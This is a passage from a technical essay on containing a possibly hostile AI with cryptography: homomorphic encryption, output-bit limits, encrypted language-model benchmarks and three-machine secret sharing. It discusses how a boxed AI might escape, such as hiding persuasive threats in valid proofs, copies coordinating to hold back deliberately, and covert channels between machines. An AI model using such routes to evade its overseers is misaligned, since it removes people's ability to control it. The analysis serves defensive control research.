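The distinction is good, but less reassuring than it seems. People believe that these problems are infeasible mainly because capable people have tried to solve them and failed, which is weaker evidence about what a far more capable mind could do. AI systems are now trying to solve them too. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed the timing because the world is just now moving to encryption based on newer problems. He hoped that, in the best case, people would come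 to trust those problems more, but he acknowledged that AI might undermine all of them.

The harm a bug can do depends on where it is. A bug in the computer that runs the encrypted program can spoil the answer, but it can't reveal anything, because the computer doesn't have the key. A bug in the key-generation or encryption software can undo the whole guarantee. Christiano thought that most failures in practice come from the system around the cryptography, which in this case would be extremely simple.

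### Certifying a mind that a hostile one designed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, did not attack the encryption. His objection was to the use Christiano had in mind for it. For the box to be worth having, three things must be true at the same time:

- People can prove that a mind is friendly even if a hostile superintelligence built it.
- People can build a hostile superintelligence.
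- People cannot yet build a friendly AI directly.

Yudkowsky gave this combination a very low probability. The proof techniques he was considering were meant to help well-intentioned programmers preserve their intentions while an AI repeatedly modified itself. They would not work on a finished mind from a hostile source, which he expected would require considerably stronger techniques. Anyone who had those stronger techniques could presumably build a friendly AI without help.

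Christiano replied that he gave an equally low probability to people building a friendly AI before a hostile one. He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps if a superintelligence writes the proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The difficulty would then be defining friendliness in a formal language, which Christiano conceded might be as hard as the original problem. Another commenter argued that any box was bound to have some flaw its designers had missed. Christiano answered, "The weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine."

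The exchange does not undermine the quarantine, but it casts serious doubt on the original purpose. A test that wrongly passes one design in a billion would be excellent for screening random designs, but it might be worthless against a superintelligence searching for a design that wrongly passes. It is much better to ask for a mathematical proof, because a computer can check every line and the operator does not have to define anything as difficult as friendliness.

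### What the released answer can carry

Even a correct answer can be dangerous. In a follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Christiano used the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A valid proof would pass a proof checker but could still contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the AI more influence.

How much information the AI can hide in its answer depends on how many different answers would pass the test. If a thousand would, choosing one conveys about 10 bits. A long proof that could be worded either of two ways in each of a thousand places can carry a thousand bits. Christiano therefore recommended problems with a single correct answer. If the operator asks for the prime factors of a large number in increasing order, only one answer can pass, and the AI can choose only whether to give it.

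For other problems, it is safest to release only the test's one-bit verdict. According to the follow-up post, the timing must be fixed too. For example, the filter could accept answers only during the first 10 minutes and always report after exactly 10 minutes.

A single bit indicating that a proof exists is not very useful to someone who wants the proof. Christiano tried to get around this by asking many separate copies of the AI one yes-or-no question each. The first copy has to find a proof one character long, the next a proof two characters long, and so on until a copy succeeds. Further copies then determine the proof one character at a time, starting from the beginning. If every copy does its best, the operator ends up with the alphabetically first proof of the shortest length, and no copy has chosen it. To motivate the copies, the operator would reward success and destroy any copy that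 failed.

The plan fails if some copies hold back on purpose, because they could steer the operator towards a proof of their own choosing. In the comments on the follow-up post, Yudkowsky argued that the copies could coordinate without exchanging messages, since each could predict what the others would do in the same situation. Christiano replied that a copy facing destruction had nothing to gain from coordinating. After other readers objected, he added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

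The question of how many output bits are safe came up again around the start of 2024, in the comments on a post by Terrisse, who was planning to build a cryptographic box. One reader wondered whether 65,536 bits might be too few to persuade a person to release the AI, but admitted they might be enough. Terrisse thought this was far too many, since it is room for 8,192 characters of ordinary text, and expected even 256 bits (32 characters) to be too many if people were going to study the output closely. Terrisse would not approve of building a superintelligence even if nobody planned to decrypt anything, but considered a box with no output better than no box.

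Neither of them had evidence for a particular number, and such evidence would be hard to get. Nobody can experiment with a superintelligence to find out how short a persuasive message can be, and the answer surely depends on who reads it. The operator also has to add up the bits from every run, because a thousand runs that each release one bit can communicate as much as one run that releases a thousand, if the copies can coordinate in the way Yudkowsky feared.

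### The encrypted run in the test case

It matters a great deal who has the secret key. If the operator has it, the operator can decrypt anything in private, and the encryption gives the verifier no evidence at all. It is still useful to an honest operator who is worried about the model. In Anthropic's security tests, for example, an encrypted model could not have used the accidental internet connection. (The test would also have been much harder to run, because the simulated computers that the model was supposed to attack would have had to be encrypted along with it.)

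Suppose instead that the verifier generates the keys, keeps the secret key and gives the operator the public one. The operator encrypts the model, runs it and returns the encrypted verdict and answer. The verifier decrypts the verdict and, if it is a "pass", the answer. For containment, the verifier doesn't need to trust the cluster, its chipmaker or the staff who maintained it during the encrypted run. If the encryption is sound, that run could not have sent a readable message to anyone without the key.

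The verdict is less certain, because anyone with the public key can encrypt the word "pass". A dishonest operator could skip the test and return any answer with a false verdict. The untrusted model can't do this because it doesn't control the computer, but the verifier needs another reason to believe that the operator ran the test.

A more serious gap is that the verifier can't tell whether the encrypted run was the only one. The operator needed a readable copy of the model to encrypt it, and could have run that copy too, on the same cluster or in another building. The encrypted output would be just as convincing. The second run would also be easy to hide, because homomorphic encryption slows a computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, so one that takes a week under encryption takes about ten minutes or less without it.

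The verifier could close part of this gap by encrypting the model so that the operator never had a readable copy, but it would then have to be sure that nobody else had kept one. Whoever trained the model also ran it many times in readable form, since training means running a model on examples and adjusting it. Christiano conceded a version of this problem in 2010, when he wrote that once somebody has designed a dangerous AI, people might decide to run it on their own.

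## What homomorphic encryption costs and which hardness assumptions it needs

*FHE Can't Save Us*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that its author has since revised, accepts that fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) could contain an AI in principle. Its objection is that nobody will pay for it. The post has in mind encrypting everything from training to safety testing, and it makes four arguments:

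- FHE makes a computation 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower.
- Special chips will not help much, because encryption increases the amount of data and the number of operations on any hardware. Even several breakthroughs might only bring the slowdown down to 10 to 100 times, and ordinary AI chips would improve in the meantime.
- AI companies build models in order to release them, so the companies best able to contain a model have the least commercial reason to do it.
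- If containment worked, whoever held the keys and ran the tests would decide whether to release a superintelligence, which is a dangerous amount of power.

### Depth and the nine-second multiplication

According to the post's estimate, FHE takes time proportional to λ⁴ · 2^*L*. Here λ is the security level, typically 128 bits, and *L* is the circuit depth, the number of operations that have to happen one after another. Each extra step would double the time, so for a computation only 100 steps deep, the factor 2^*L* would be about 10³⁰. If this estimate were right, no hardware could ever run a language model under encryption.

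Something like this does happen in the integer scheme without bootstrapping, because each multiplication roughly doubles the number of bits of noise, so the key would have to double in length with every further step. But the post's claim that its formula already includes bootstrapping is wrong, because bootstrapping makes an operation take about the same amount of computation however many came before it. Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, describes the depth as "effectively unlimited" in schemes that refresh the noise after every gate.

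Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, counted the bootstraps that two small language models needed to write text under encryption. In the basic version of their system, each additional token (a word or part of a word) required 48 bootstraps per block of encrypted data in a model with six layers, and 96 in a model with twelve. Doubling the number of layers therefore doubled the number of bootstraps. If each step had doubled the work, six more layers would have multiplied it by at least 64.

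The post also says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about nine seconds. That is plausible for schemes that encrypt each bit separately. *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports that TFHE, one such scheme, takes even longer, about 30 seconds for two 16-bit integers.

Encrypted language models mostly use a different scheme, CKKS, which takes its name from the initials of its four inventors. It encrypts thousands of numbers together and multiplies them all at once. The results are slightly inexact, which neural networks tolerate well. On one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, Kanpak and Unat measured 368 milliseconds for a bootstrap. It refreshes 16,384 numbers and allows 13 successive multiplications before the next one, and each multiplication takes about a thousandth as long as the bootstrap. Spread over all the numbers, that comes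 to less than two microseconds per multiplication, about five million times less than nine seconds. (This flatters CKKS a little, since real programs rarely fill every place, and they also need other operations.)

### Language models under encryption

A language model first reads the prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. Most measurements cover only one of these stages.

The best evidence on reading a prompt comes from *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which timed the same model with and without encryption. On one Nvidia B200 chip, Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, read a 128-token prompt in 0.02 seconds without encryption and 241 seconds with it, a slowdown of about 12,000 times. The slowdown was about 5,700 times for BERT-Base, an older and much smaller language model, and about 230 times for ResNet-20, a small image classifier. The ResNet-20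 figure is well below the range in *FHE Can't Save Us*. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) nearly matched Cerium's speed on an H100 with their open-source system, Themis, but have not yet reported how accurate the encrypted model is.

The figures for writing are less consistent. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 100 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. That figure comes from timing the parts of the model separately and adding up the results. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rebuilt version of Cachemir took 8.2 minutes on the same type of chip, about five times as long. ROSETTA's own method took 5.2 minutes.

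In many such systems, the user decrypts each token, re-encrypts it and sends it back before the model can write the next. This is unsuitable for containment, because someone would read the model's output before any test had approved it. Kanpak and Unat kept everything encrypted until the end, including the choice of each token. Their largest complete run used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The first token took 1.3 hours and each later one about nine minutes.

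On 30 November 2026 the Belgian company Belfort released Bel-0, which also chooses its tokens under encryption. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B at about two tokens a second.

| System | Model | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 1 B200 | 241 s to read 128 tokens |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 8 B200s | 43 s to read 128 tokens |
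| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 366 s to read 128 tokens |
| ROSETTA, by Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 1 A100 | 5.2 min per token written |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 1 H100 | 544 s per token written |
| Bel-0, described by Faisal | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 B200s | about 0.5 s per token written |

Faisal calls Bel-0 "about 70 times slower than a normal chatbot". That figure seems to compare how long one user waits. Eight B200s can normally serve many users at once, so the slowdown per chip must be larger. Even so, a 70-fold slowdown is within the range that *FHE Can't Save Us* said would take several breakthroughs to reach, and Belfort reached it on ordinary AI chips.

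### Accelerator chips

In early 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip built for FHE. It was up to 5,000 times faster than a top Intel server processor, according to a report quoted on Slashdot. Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes it as more a proof of concept than an already useful chip.

AI chips are already far faster than server processors at this work, which also makes the figure of 5,000 less impressive. Yu and colleagues made Cachemir 158 times faster by moving it from a server processor to an A100. On those numbers, Heracles would be about 30 times faster than an A100, although the two comparisons used different programs and different processors.

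Other designs suggest gains of a similar size. *WHET* (2026) describes an accelerator that completes a bootstrap in under a millisecond and is 12 to 15 times faster than earlier work on a B200. Jayashankar and colleagues found that eight B200s with good software came within a factor of 4.4 of the fastest of the accelerator designs they examined. The speeds of those designs were simulated, and none of the chips has enough memory for a model as large as Llama 3 8B.

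Better software has helped about as much as new chips. *AscendFHE* (2026) cut bootstrap time on an Ascend AI chip from 870 to 189 milliseconds, but this and other changes made Llama 3 8B only 1.59 times faster overall.

*FHE Can't Save Us* is right that encryption inflates the data on any hardware. The weights of Llama 3 8B normally take up about 16 gigabytes, and Jayashankar and colleagues found that preparing them for encrypted computing expands them to 112 terabytes. They then reduced this to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repetition in the prepared weights. Special chips will probably run FHE about ten times faster than AI chips, which is useful but not enough to offset a 12,000-fold slowdown.

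### The test case at a measured slowdown

Suppose the untrusted model in the test case is about the size of Llama 3 8B and would normally run for a week on its cluster. At Cerium's measured slowdown of 12,000 times, the encrypted run would take 12,000 weeks, or about 230 years, on the same chips. To finish in a week, the operator would need at least 12,000 times as many chips.

But the operator may not need a full week of ordinary computing. At Bel-0's speed, eight B200s could generate about 1.2 million tokens in a week, roughly the length of ten novels. That is more than enough to think about one question and give one approved answer. An encrypted run is now practical for a small model that only reads and writes text.

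Three things would make a realistic run more expensive:

- The models that worry people most are much larger. By Kanpak and Unat's calculation, Llama 3 70B needs about 3.7 times as many bootstraps per token as Llama 3 8B.
- These systems encrypt the prompt but leave the model's weights readable. The model still can't signal anything it works out during the run, because the chip performs the same steps whatever the prompt says. But somebody could copy the weights and run the model elsewhere. Encrypting them too would cost more, and Cerium's way of shrinking them relies on their being readable.
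- A model that writes and runs its own programs would need those programs to run under encryption as well. Bian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of more than 125 works, explain that programs behave quite differently under FHE, because the computer can't see the data it is working on. As in Gentry's file search, it can take no shortcuts.

Nobody appears to have trained a large language model under FHE. The examples of encrypted training in the survey *Wildest Dreams* (2024) include logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and recognising handwritten digits. Training a large language model means processing an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights, which would also have to be encrypted. At a slowdown of 12,000 times, a training run that normally takes 1,000 chips a month would need 12 million chips to finish in the same time. So *FHE Can't Save Us*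 still seems right that nobody can feasibly encrypt the whole development of a leading model, even though its formula is wrong.

### Incentives and keys

The post's commercial argument, that FHE is not yet commercially viable for any application, is partly out of date. Belfort told Faisal that Google is its first customer and that it also works with LG, Swift and NATO. Google also has its own FHE compiler, HEIR. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) reports that the compiler can convert four small but nontrivial AI models to work on encrypted data.

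These customers want to hide their data, and there is no sign of a market for containment. But the same improvements serve both purposes, so the overhead of containment can fall even if no one funds containment directly. An AI company still gains nothing commercially by making its own model 70 times slower.

The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, but it also applies to a company with sole access to an unencrypted model. Encryption could even spread power more widely, because several parties can share a key. Narasimhan describes free software in which each party keeps one share of the key and decryption requires every share. *FHE Can't Save Us* proposes sharing the computation as well, and estimates that this would multiply the overhead by another 100 or more. Sharing only the key avoids nearly all of that added overhead, although any one party can then block the release.

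### Learning with errors

The security of modern FHE rests on a problem called learning with errors. It asks someone to find secret numbers from equations that are all slightly wrong. Here is a tiny example in which the numbers wrap around at 23, as hours do at 12 on a clock:

4*x* + 7*y* ≈ 2

9*x* + 2*y* ≈ 13

The secret is *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. The correct right-hand sides would be 1 and 14, so each given value is off by one. Solving the equations with school algebra as if they were exact gives *x* = 2 and *y* = 9, so *y* is off by four. Algebra combines equations, and each combination also combines and magnifies their errors.

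With two unknowns, an attacker can easily try all 529 possibilities, given a few more equations to check them against. Real systems have far more unknowns. ROSETTA, for example, uses 1,024 in one of its two schemes, and nobody knows a feasible way to solve a problem of that size, even with a quantum computer.

To encrypt a message, the key holder makes a new equation from the secret numbers, scales the message up so that the small error can't obscure it, and adds it to the right-hand side. Anyone who knows the secret numbers can compute the left-hand side and subtract it. The right-hand side looks random to everyone else.

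This is a computational assumption, so no proof rules out a fast method. Anyone who found one could also read encrypted data they had recorded years earlier, so anything the encrypted model had tried to send out could become readable long after the week was over.

Practical systems make further assumptions:

- For speed, CKKS uses equations whose coefficients follow a regular pattern. This version is called ring learning with errors, and an attack might exploit the pattern.
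- Kanpak and Unat point out that every system that bootstraps in practice assumes it is safe to publish a secret key encrypted under itself.
- CKKS has a known weakness: an attacker who receives decrypted results may be able to recover the key. Kanpak and Unat avoid it because their user never returns a decrypted result to the server. In the test case, the verifier would have to guard against this before showing the operator the answer.

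A larger safety margin would make everything slower. Kanpak and Unat work at the usual 128-bit security level, at which the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Their encrypted blocks are large enough to allow 13 multiplications between bootstraps. Blocks half the size would allow none at the same security level.

### What happened to confidence in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, though nobody had yet put HAWK into use. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find what experts had missed in two years of review. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's report, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896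 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

HAWK depends on a different lattice problem, in which the attacker must find how to turn one description of a lattice into another. The attack therefore doesn't by itself weaken learning with errors, but it does weaken the general argument that a lattice problem must be hard because experts have tried for years to solve it.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* followed on 5 December. The companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

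No published result from 2026 appears to break learning with errors at the sizes that FHE uses, and Belfort still gave Bel-0's security as 128 bits on 30 November. But this is less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier, because outsiders can't check which problems the restricted findings concern. Everyone is supposed to be able to test a computational assumption equally well. If two American companies and their government know more about it than anyone else, a verifier from a rival state has good reason to be less confident in it than they are.

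In the comment that Willison quoted in July, Matthew Green mentioned the especially bad possibility that we live in "Minicrypt". Cryptographers use this name for a hypothetical world where secret-key encryption is possible but public-key encryption is not. FHE could not exist there either, because a key holder can turn it into public-key encryption by publishing a list of encrypted zeros, as in the integer scheme. FHE would therefore be one of the first things lost if AI systems kept finding attacks, while ordinary secret-key encryption might survive.

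### Whether the host computed correctly

Encryption hides the data but does not by itself guarantee a correct result, as Jayashankar and colleagues point out. Jayashankar and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Kanpak and Unat all assume that the server follows the instructions. In the shared computations that Narasimhan describes, a dishonest participant can return a properly encrypted but false value, and the software will not detect it.

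This is why the operator in the test case could skip the safety test and return an encrypted "pass". The simplest remedy is for the verifier to repeat the whole computation, which doesn't require the secret key, but the verifier would then need as many chips as the operator.

Verifiable homomorphic encryption avoids the repetition. The operator returns the encrypted result with a proof that it came from the agreed program and encrypted input. Checking such a proof can be quick, but producing it usually takes much longer than the computation itself, which multiplies the already large slowdown from homomorphic encryption. In Jayashankar and colleagues' system, a proof for Llama 3 8B processing a single 128-token prompt would have to cover 5,890 bootstraps and all the arithmetic between them. At present, such proofs are probably practical only for small computations. The safety test might be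 small enough if it is simple, such as checking that a short mathematical proof is valid.

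## Splitting a program between machines that must not communicate

Under homomorphic encryption, one computer holds the entire program, and only an unproved mathematical assumption keeps it unreadable. An alternative is to divide the program among several computers so that each holds only random numbers. This needs no computational assumption and can be much faster, but the computers must never combine what they hold, even though they have to exchange messages constantly to run the program.

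### Sharing a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) discusses a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution was secret sharing, which splits data into pieces called shares. A chosen number of shares is enough to recover the data, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

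The simplest version uses a straight line, because it takes two points to determine one. Suppose a dealer wants to split a secret among three machines so that any two can recover it. The dealer picks a random slope and uses the line with that slope whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret. Machine 1 gets the line's height at *x* = 1, machine 2 at *x* = 2, and machine 3 at *x* = 3. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, here 7, so 7 counts as 0 and 8 counts as 1.

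| | Line | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret, 3 | 3 + 2*x* | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Second secret, 2 | 2 + 4*x* | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum of the shares | 5 + 6*x* | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Machine 1 cannot work out the first secret from its share, 5. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 5. If the secret were 1, the slope would have to be 4. Each of the seven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all seven are still equally likely. More computing power doesn't help, because the share contains no information about the secret, a property called information-theoretic security.

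Machines 1 and 2 can find the secret by combining their shares, which are 5 and 0. The slope is 0 − 5 = −5, which is the same as 2 modulo 7. Going back one step from 5 gives the secret, 5 − 2 = 3.

### Computing on shares

To add two secrets, each machine adds its own two shares, as shown in the last row of the table. The results lie on a new line whose height at zero is 5, the sum of the secrets. The addition requires no messages between the machines, and no machine needs access to either secret.

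Secure multi-party computation extends this to whole programs. In 1988, two groups independently showed that this was possible without computational assumptions: Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, and Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård in *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols*.

Multiplication is harder. If each machine multiplies its two shares, the results are 2, 0 and 0. These points lie on a parabola, because multiplying two lines gives a parabola. They still lead to the right answer, 6, but recovering it now takes all three machines instead of two. Another multiplication would produce a curve that needs four points, and there are only three machines. Ben-Or and colleagues also point out that the parabola isn't fully random, because it is always the product of two lines. Revealing its points could therefore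 reveal more than the answer.

The machines have to turn the parabola back into a random line without finding out the product. Chaum and colleagues do this by hiding the product behind a random number:

1. Each machine picks a random number and shares it with the others twice, once on a random parabola and once on a random line. The machines add up all three contributions. They now have shares of a random number that none of them knows, which is 4 in this example.
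2. Each machine adds its parabola share of the random number to its share of the product, and publishes the result.
3. The published values reveal the product plus the random number. Here that is 6 + 4, or 3 modulo 7. It says nothing about the product, because nobody knows the 4.
4. Each machine subtracts its line share of the random number from the published 3. The new shares lie on a line whose height at zero is 6.

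| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Height at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the shares (parabola) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Random number (parabola) | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum of the two, published | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Same random number (line) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Published 3 minus the line share | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

No machine could do this alone, because it takes all three points to determine a parabola. The machines therefore have to exchange messages to multiply, but not to add.

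Programs for this method usually work on bits. In a suitable number system, adding two bits gives XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, and multiplying them gives AND. As in the integer scheme, addition and multiplication are enough to run whole programs. Every AND gate requires a message, while XOR gates add almost no work.

### Why two machines are not enough

Two machines would provide only two points, too few to determine the parabola. No cleverer method would help if the two start with only their own inputs and independent random numbers. Ben-Or and colleagues give the example of OR, which is 1 if at least one of two bits is 1.

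Suppose Alice and Bob each have a bit and want to learn the OR and nothing else. If Alice has a 1, she already knows the answer is 1, so their conversation must look the same to her whether Bob has a 0 or a 1. Likewise, if Bob has a 1, it must look the same to him whatever Alice has. Any conversation that could happen when both have a 1 must therefore still be possible if only Bob's bit changes to 0, and also if only Alice's does. But each of them chooses what to send using only their own bit, their own random numbers and the messages so far. So the same conversation must also be possible when both bits are 0, and it would then end with the wrong answer.

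Ben-Or and colleagues proved that their method keeps the inputs private as long as fewer than half of the machines pool their data, and that no method can do better for every function. The minimum is therefore three machines, and with three the guarantee holds only if no two of them pool their data. If faulty machines may also send false messages, fewer than a third of the machines can be faulty, so tolerating one takes at least four machines.

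Both 1988 papers assume that each pair of machines has a private line. Chaum and colleagues note that people could provide one by writing messages on paper and handing them over. They also assume that reliable participants "do not leak secret information to other participants". This is a modest condition for most uses of multi-party computation, but ensuring that it holds is almost the whole problem of containment.

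### Terrisse's proposal

In July 2026 Terrisse, who had been working on a cryptographic box since 2023, proposed using these results to contain an AI without relying on any computational assumption. The person holding the dangerous program splits it into three shares and sends one to each of three computers. As in Christiano's box, the computers run a public interpreter and treat the program as data. They return shares of the result, and only someone who receives all the shares can read it. Padding the program hides its true length.

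Terrisse's first plan, around the start of 2024, relied on a published scheme for quantum computers that was supposed to combine fully homomorphic encryption with perfect secrecy and make programs at most three times slower. Four months later, in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme*, Terrisse reported that whoever ran an encrypted program could learn something about it from the computation. Terrisse emailed the scheme's designer but received no reply confirming the flaw.

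That post also describes an early version of the split, in which one party received a random key, the other received the program combined with that key, and the two were not allowed to communicate. This worked for any program made of XOR gates. Terrisse then had a computer try every possible pair of instructions for the two parties on two-bit functions, and found none that worked for any other kind of program.

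The 2026 proposal comes with working code. Terrisse used it to run three cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at each step by a fixed rule.

| Automaton | Gates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 60, 256 cells | XOR only | About 133,000 steps per second, with no messages |
| Rule 110, 256 cells | XOR and AND | About 4,000 steps per second |
| Game of Life, running a large pattern called Breeder 1 | XOR and AND | About one second per step, a third of the speed without the protocol |

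Rule 110 and the Game of Life can in principle carry out any computation, including an AI model, although running one that way would be impractical. The prototype shows that the arithmetic works and takes little computation. It doesn't test containment, because all three shares were on one computer, in separate lists in the same program's memory, and anyone who could read that memory could read all of them.

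### What the argument needs

Terrisse's argument resembles Christiano's reduction, in which a detectable effect would break the encryption. Here a detectable effect would contradict a theorem. If a dangerous program could make one of the computers blow up, for example, the owner of that computer would learn something about the program from the explosion, which the theorem rules out. The argument has four premises:

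1. The shares and messages that any one machine receives are equally likely whatever the program is.
2. Everything the machine does to its surroundings depends only on those numbers, its own random numbers and public instructions.
3. The dealer and the machines choose their random numbers properly and keep them private.
4. Nobody, and no physical process, combines information from two or more of the machines.

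If all four premises are true, the program has no effect on anything until someone combines the shares of the result. The first premise follows from the theorem. The second is hard to doubt, and the third is the same kind of condition as in the coin example.

The fourth premise is much more demanding. Terrisse considers the surroundings of each computer separately and correctly concludes that nothing in any one of them can depend on the program. But any two of the machines together hold the whole program. For two programs *A* and *B*, the 1988 results guarantee that

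P(what leaves machine 1 | *A* ran) = P(what leaves machine 1 | *B* ran),

and the same for machines 2 and 3. They don't guarantee it for what leaves machines 1 and 2 taken together. A radio receiver outside one building would pick up noise, while someone with recordings from two buildings might be able to reconstruct the model. The problem of isolating a program from the world has become the problem of isolating machines from one another.

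In some ways this is an improvement. As with encryption, the program can't send a readable message through a hidden exit in any one machine. It also can't make the machines pool their shares, because it doesn't control any of them. If the three operators are honest and their equipment has independent faults, a hostile program would have great difficulty getting a readable message out.

Splitting a program also has disadvantages compared with encrypting it. One small computer can protect a secret key, but each share of a split program is as large as the program itself, and three computers must keep the shares separate for the entire run. Hidden radios would not expose an encrypted program, but they could expose a split one if the same manufacturer put them in all three machines.

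### Leaks from every share

A leak could reveal part of the program without including whole shares. In the number system that Terrisse's prototype uses, adding all three shares of a bit gives the bit itself, so one leaked bit from each machine, though meaningless alone, could help reveal one bit of the program.

Sharing modulo a large prime withstands leakage better. *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (2026) reviews proofs about an adversary who learns any one bit of information about each share. In 2018 Benhamouda, Degwekar, Ishai and Rabin showed that the secret stays safe if recovering it takes at least 90.7% of the shares, and later work lowered this threshold to 66.8%. These results cover large groups of machines that leak one bit per share, so they are of little use for judging three machines that might leak for a week.

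In 1979, Shamir suggested a partial remedy of replacing the shares often without changing the secret. A share that leaked on Monday is then useless with one that leaked on Tuesday. This helps against slow or occasional leaks, but not against two leaks at the same time.

Terrisse recommends placing the machines at least a kilometre apart, in separate secure buildings with a single wire between each pair. The longest covert channel that Terrisse considers confirmed reached 87.5 metres, and researchers suspect others could reach hundreds of metres. Terrisse admits a kilometre may not be enough, and also recommends shielding each site. Distance does not protect against a listener with a receiver at every site, or against covert communication over the wires.

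Messages on the wires between machines are especially hard for a verifier to check, because they are supposed to look like random numbers, and so do shares. If a machine sent its neighbour a share instead of the fresh random number the protocol called for, an inspector who saw only that message couldn't tell. An inspector who recorded every wire could compare messages, but would also have enough information to reconstruct values inside the program.

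### Why the operators might not pool their shares

In cryptography, servers collude when they pool their shares by agreement. Many systems that split data between servers assume that this won't happen. *Silent Guardians* (2026), which describes one such two-server system, calls the assumption inherent to the approach and says that practical measures can only reduce the risk.

The usual arguments for the assumption concern incentives. *P²RAG* (2026), a design for private document search, repeats a list that Microsoft researchers published in 2011: collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal, or against the parties' business interests. Separate attackers who break into different servers may also have no way to coordinate. The paper's real-world example is a Signal service that uses trusted hardware from different makers so that users don't depend on one manufacturer.

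These reasons are sensible for protecting a document search but weaker when the secret is an extremely valuable AI model, because a large enough payment could make collusion worthwhile. Collusion would also be hard to detect. In *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) explain that if enough shareholders send each other their shares, security "completely collapses" and the dealer normally can't tell that it happened.

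Their scheme deters conspirators by giving them reason to fear one another. Any successful illegal reconstruction gives at least one participant evidence that can prove the misconduct to a judge, such as a blockchain program that confiscates a deposit. No one can frame an innocent shareholder. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the scheme to cover conspirators who use a trusted third party. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) studied similar whistleblowing proofs for a range of protocols.

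This is a good deterrent against strangers who want to make money, but it suits containment less well. A government that wanted a rival's model might not care about losing a deposit. The deterrent also fails if one organisation secretly controls enough of the machines, because that organisation has nobody to betray it. It doesn't detect accidental leaks. It also brings back a computational assumption, since the 2024 scheme relies on conspirators being unable to feasibly compute huge numbers of hashes jointly without showing each other their data.

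### A constant factor or another hundredfold

Terrisse says that splitting a program slows it only by a constant factor, whatever its length. This seems to conflict with *FHE Can't Save Us*, which estimates a further slowdown of 100 times or more on top of that from encryption. Terrisse replied in the comments that multi-party computation without encryption is "multiple orders of magnitude faster".

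The two claims are about different designs. *FHE Can't Save Us* encrypts the program first and then splits the work and the keys among several parties, so it incurs the overhead of both protections. Terrisse drops the encryption, since the shares already hide the program. In the post's formulas, the overhead of secret sharing grows in proportion to the length of the computation and with the square or cube of the number of parties. For three parties, that is also a constant factor. Using both protections helps if one group runs the machines and another holds the keys, because an attacker would have to corrupt both groups.

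Neither figure shows how much overhead splitting an AI model would add, because Terrisse's measurements didn't involve a network. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre through empty space and about 5 microseconds through glass fibre. An ordinary processor can run about 15,000 clock cycles in 5 microseconds, so waiting for a message after every AND gate would be very slow.

AND gates that don't depend on each other can share a round of messages, and the machines can prepare the random numbers in advance. The number of rounds then depends on the number of layers of AND gates, as Ben-Or and colleagues had already observed. Each step of Rule 110 took about 250 microseconds in the prototype. A straightforward circuit for it has two layers, so a kilometre of fibre would add about 10 microseconds, or 4%. For a model that needed 10,000 layers per token, the same fibre would add a twentieth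 of a second to each token.

In *Non-cryptographic fault-tolerant computing in a constant number of rounds of interaction*, Bar-Ilan and Beaver (1989) considered even one round per layer unacceptable in practice. They showed how to compute any finite function in an expected number of rounds that doesn't grow with the number of layers. Ben-Or and colleagues warn that their own constant-round method may need exponentially long messages.

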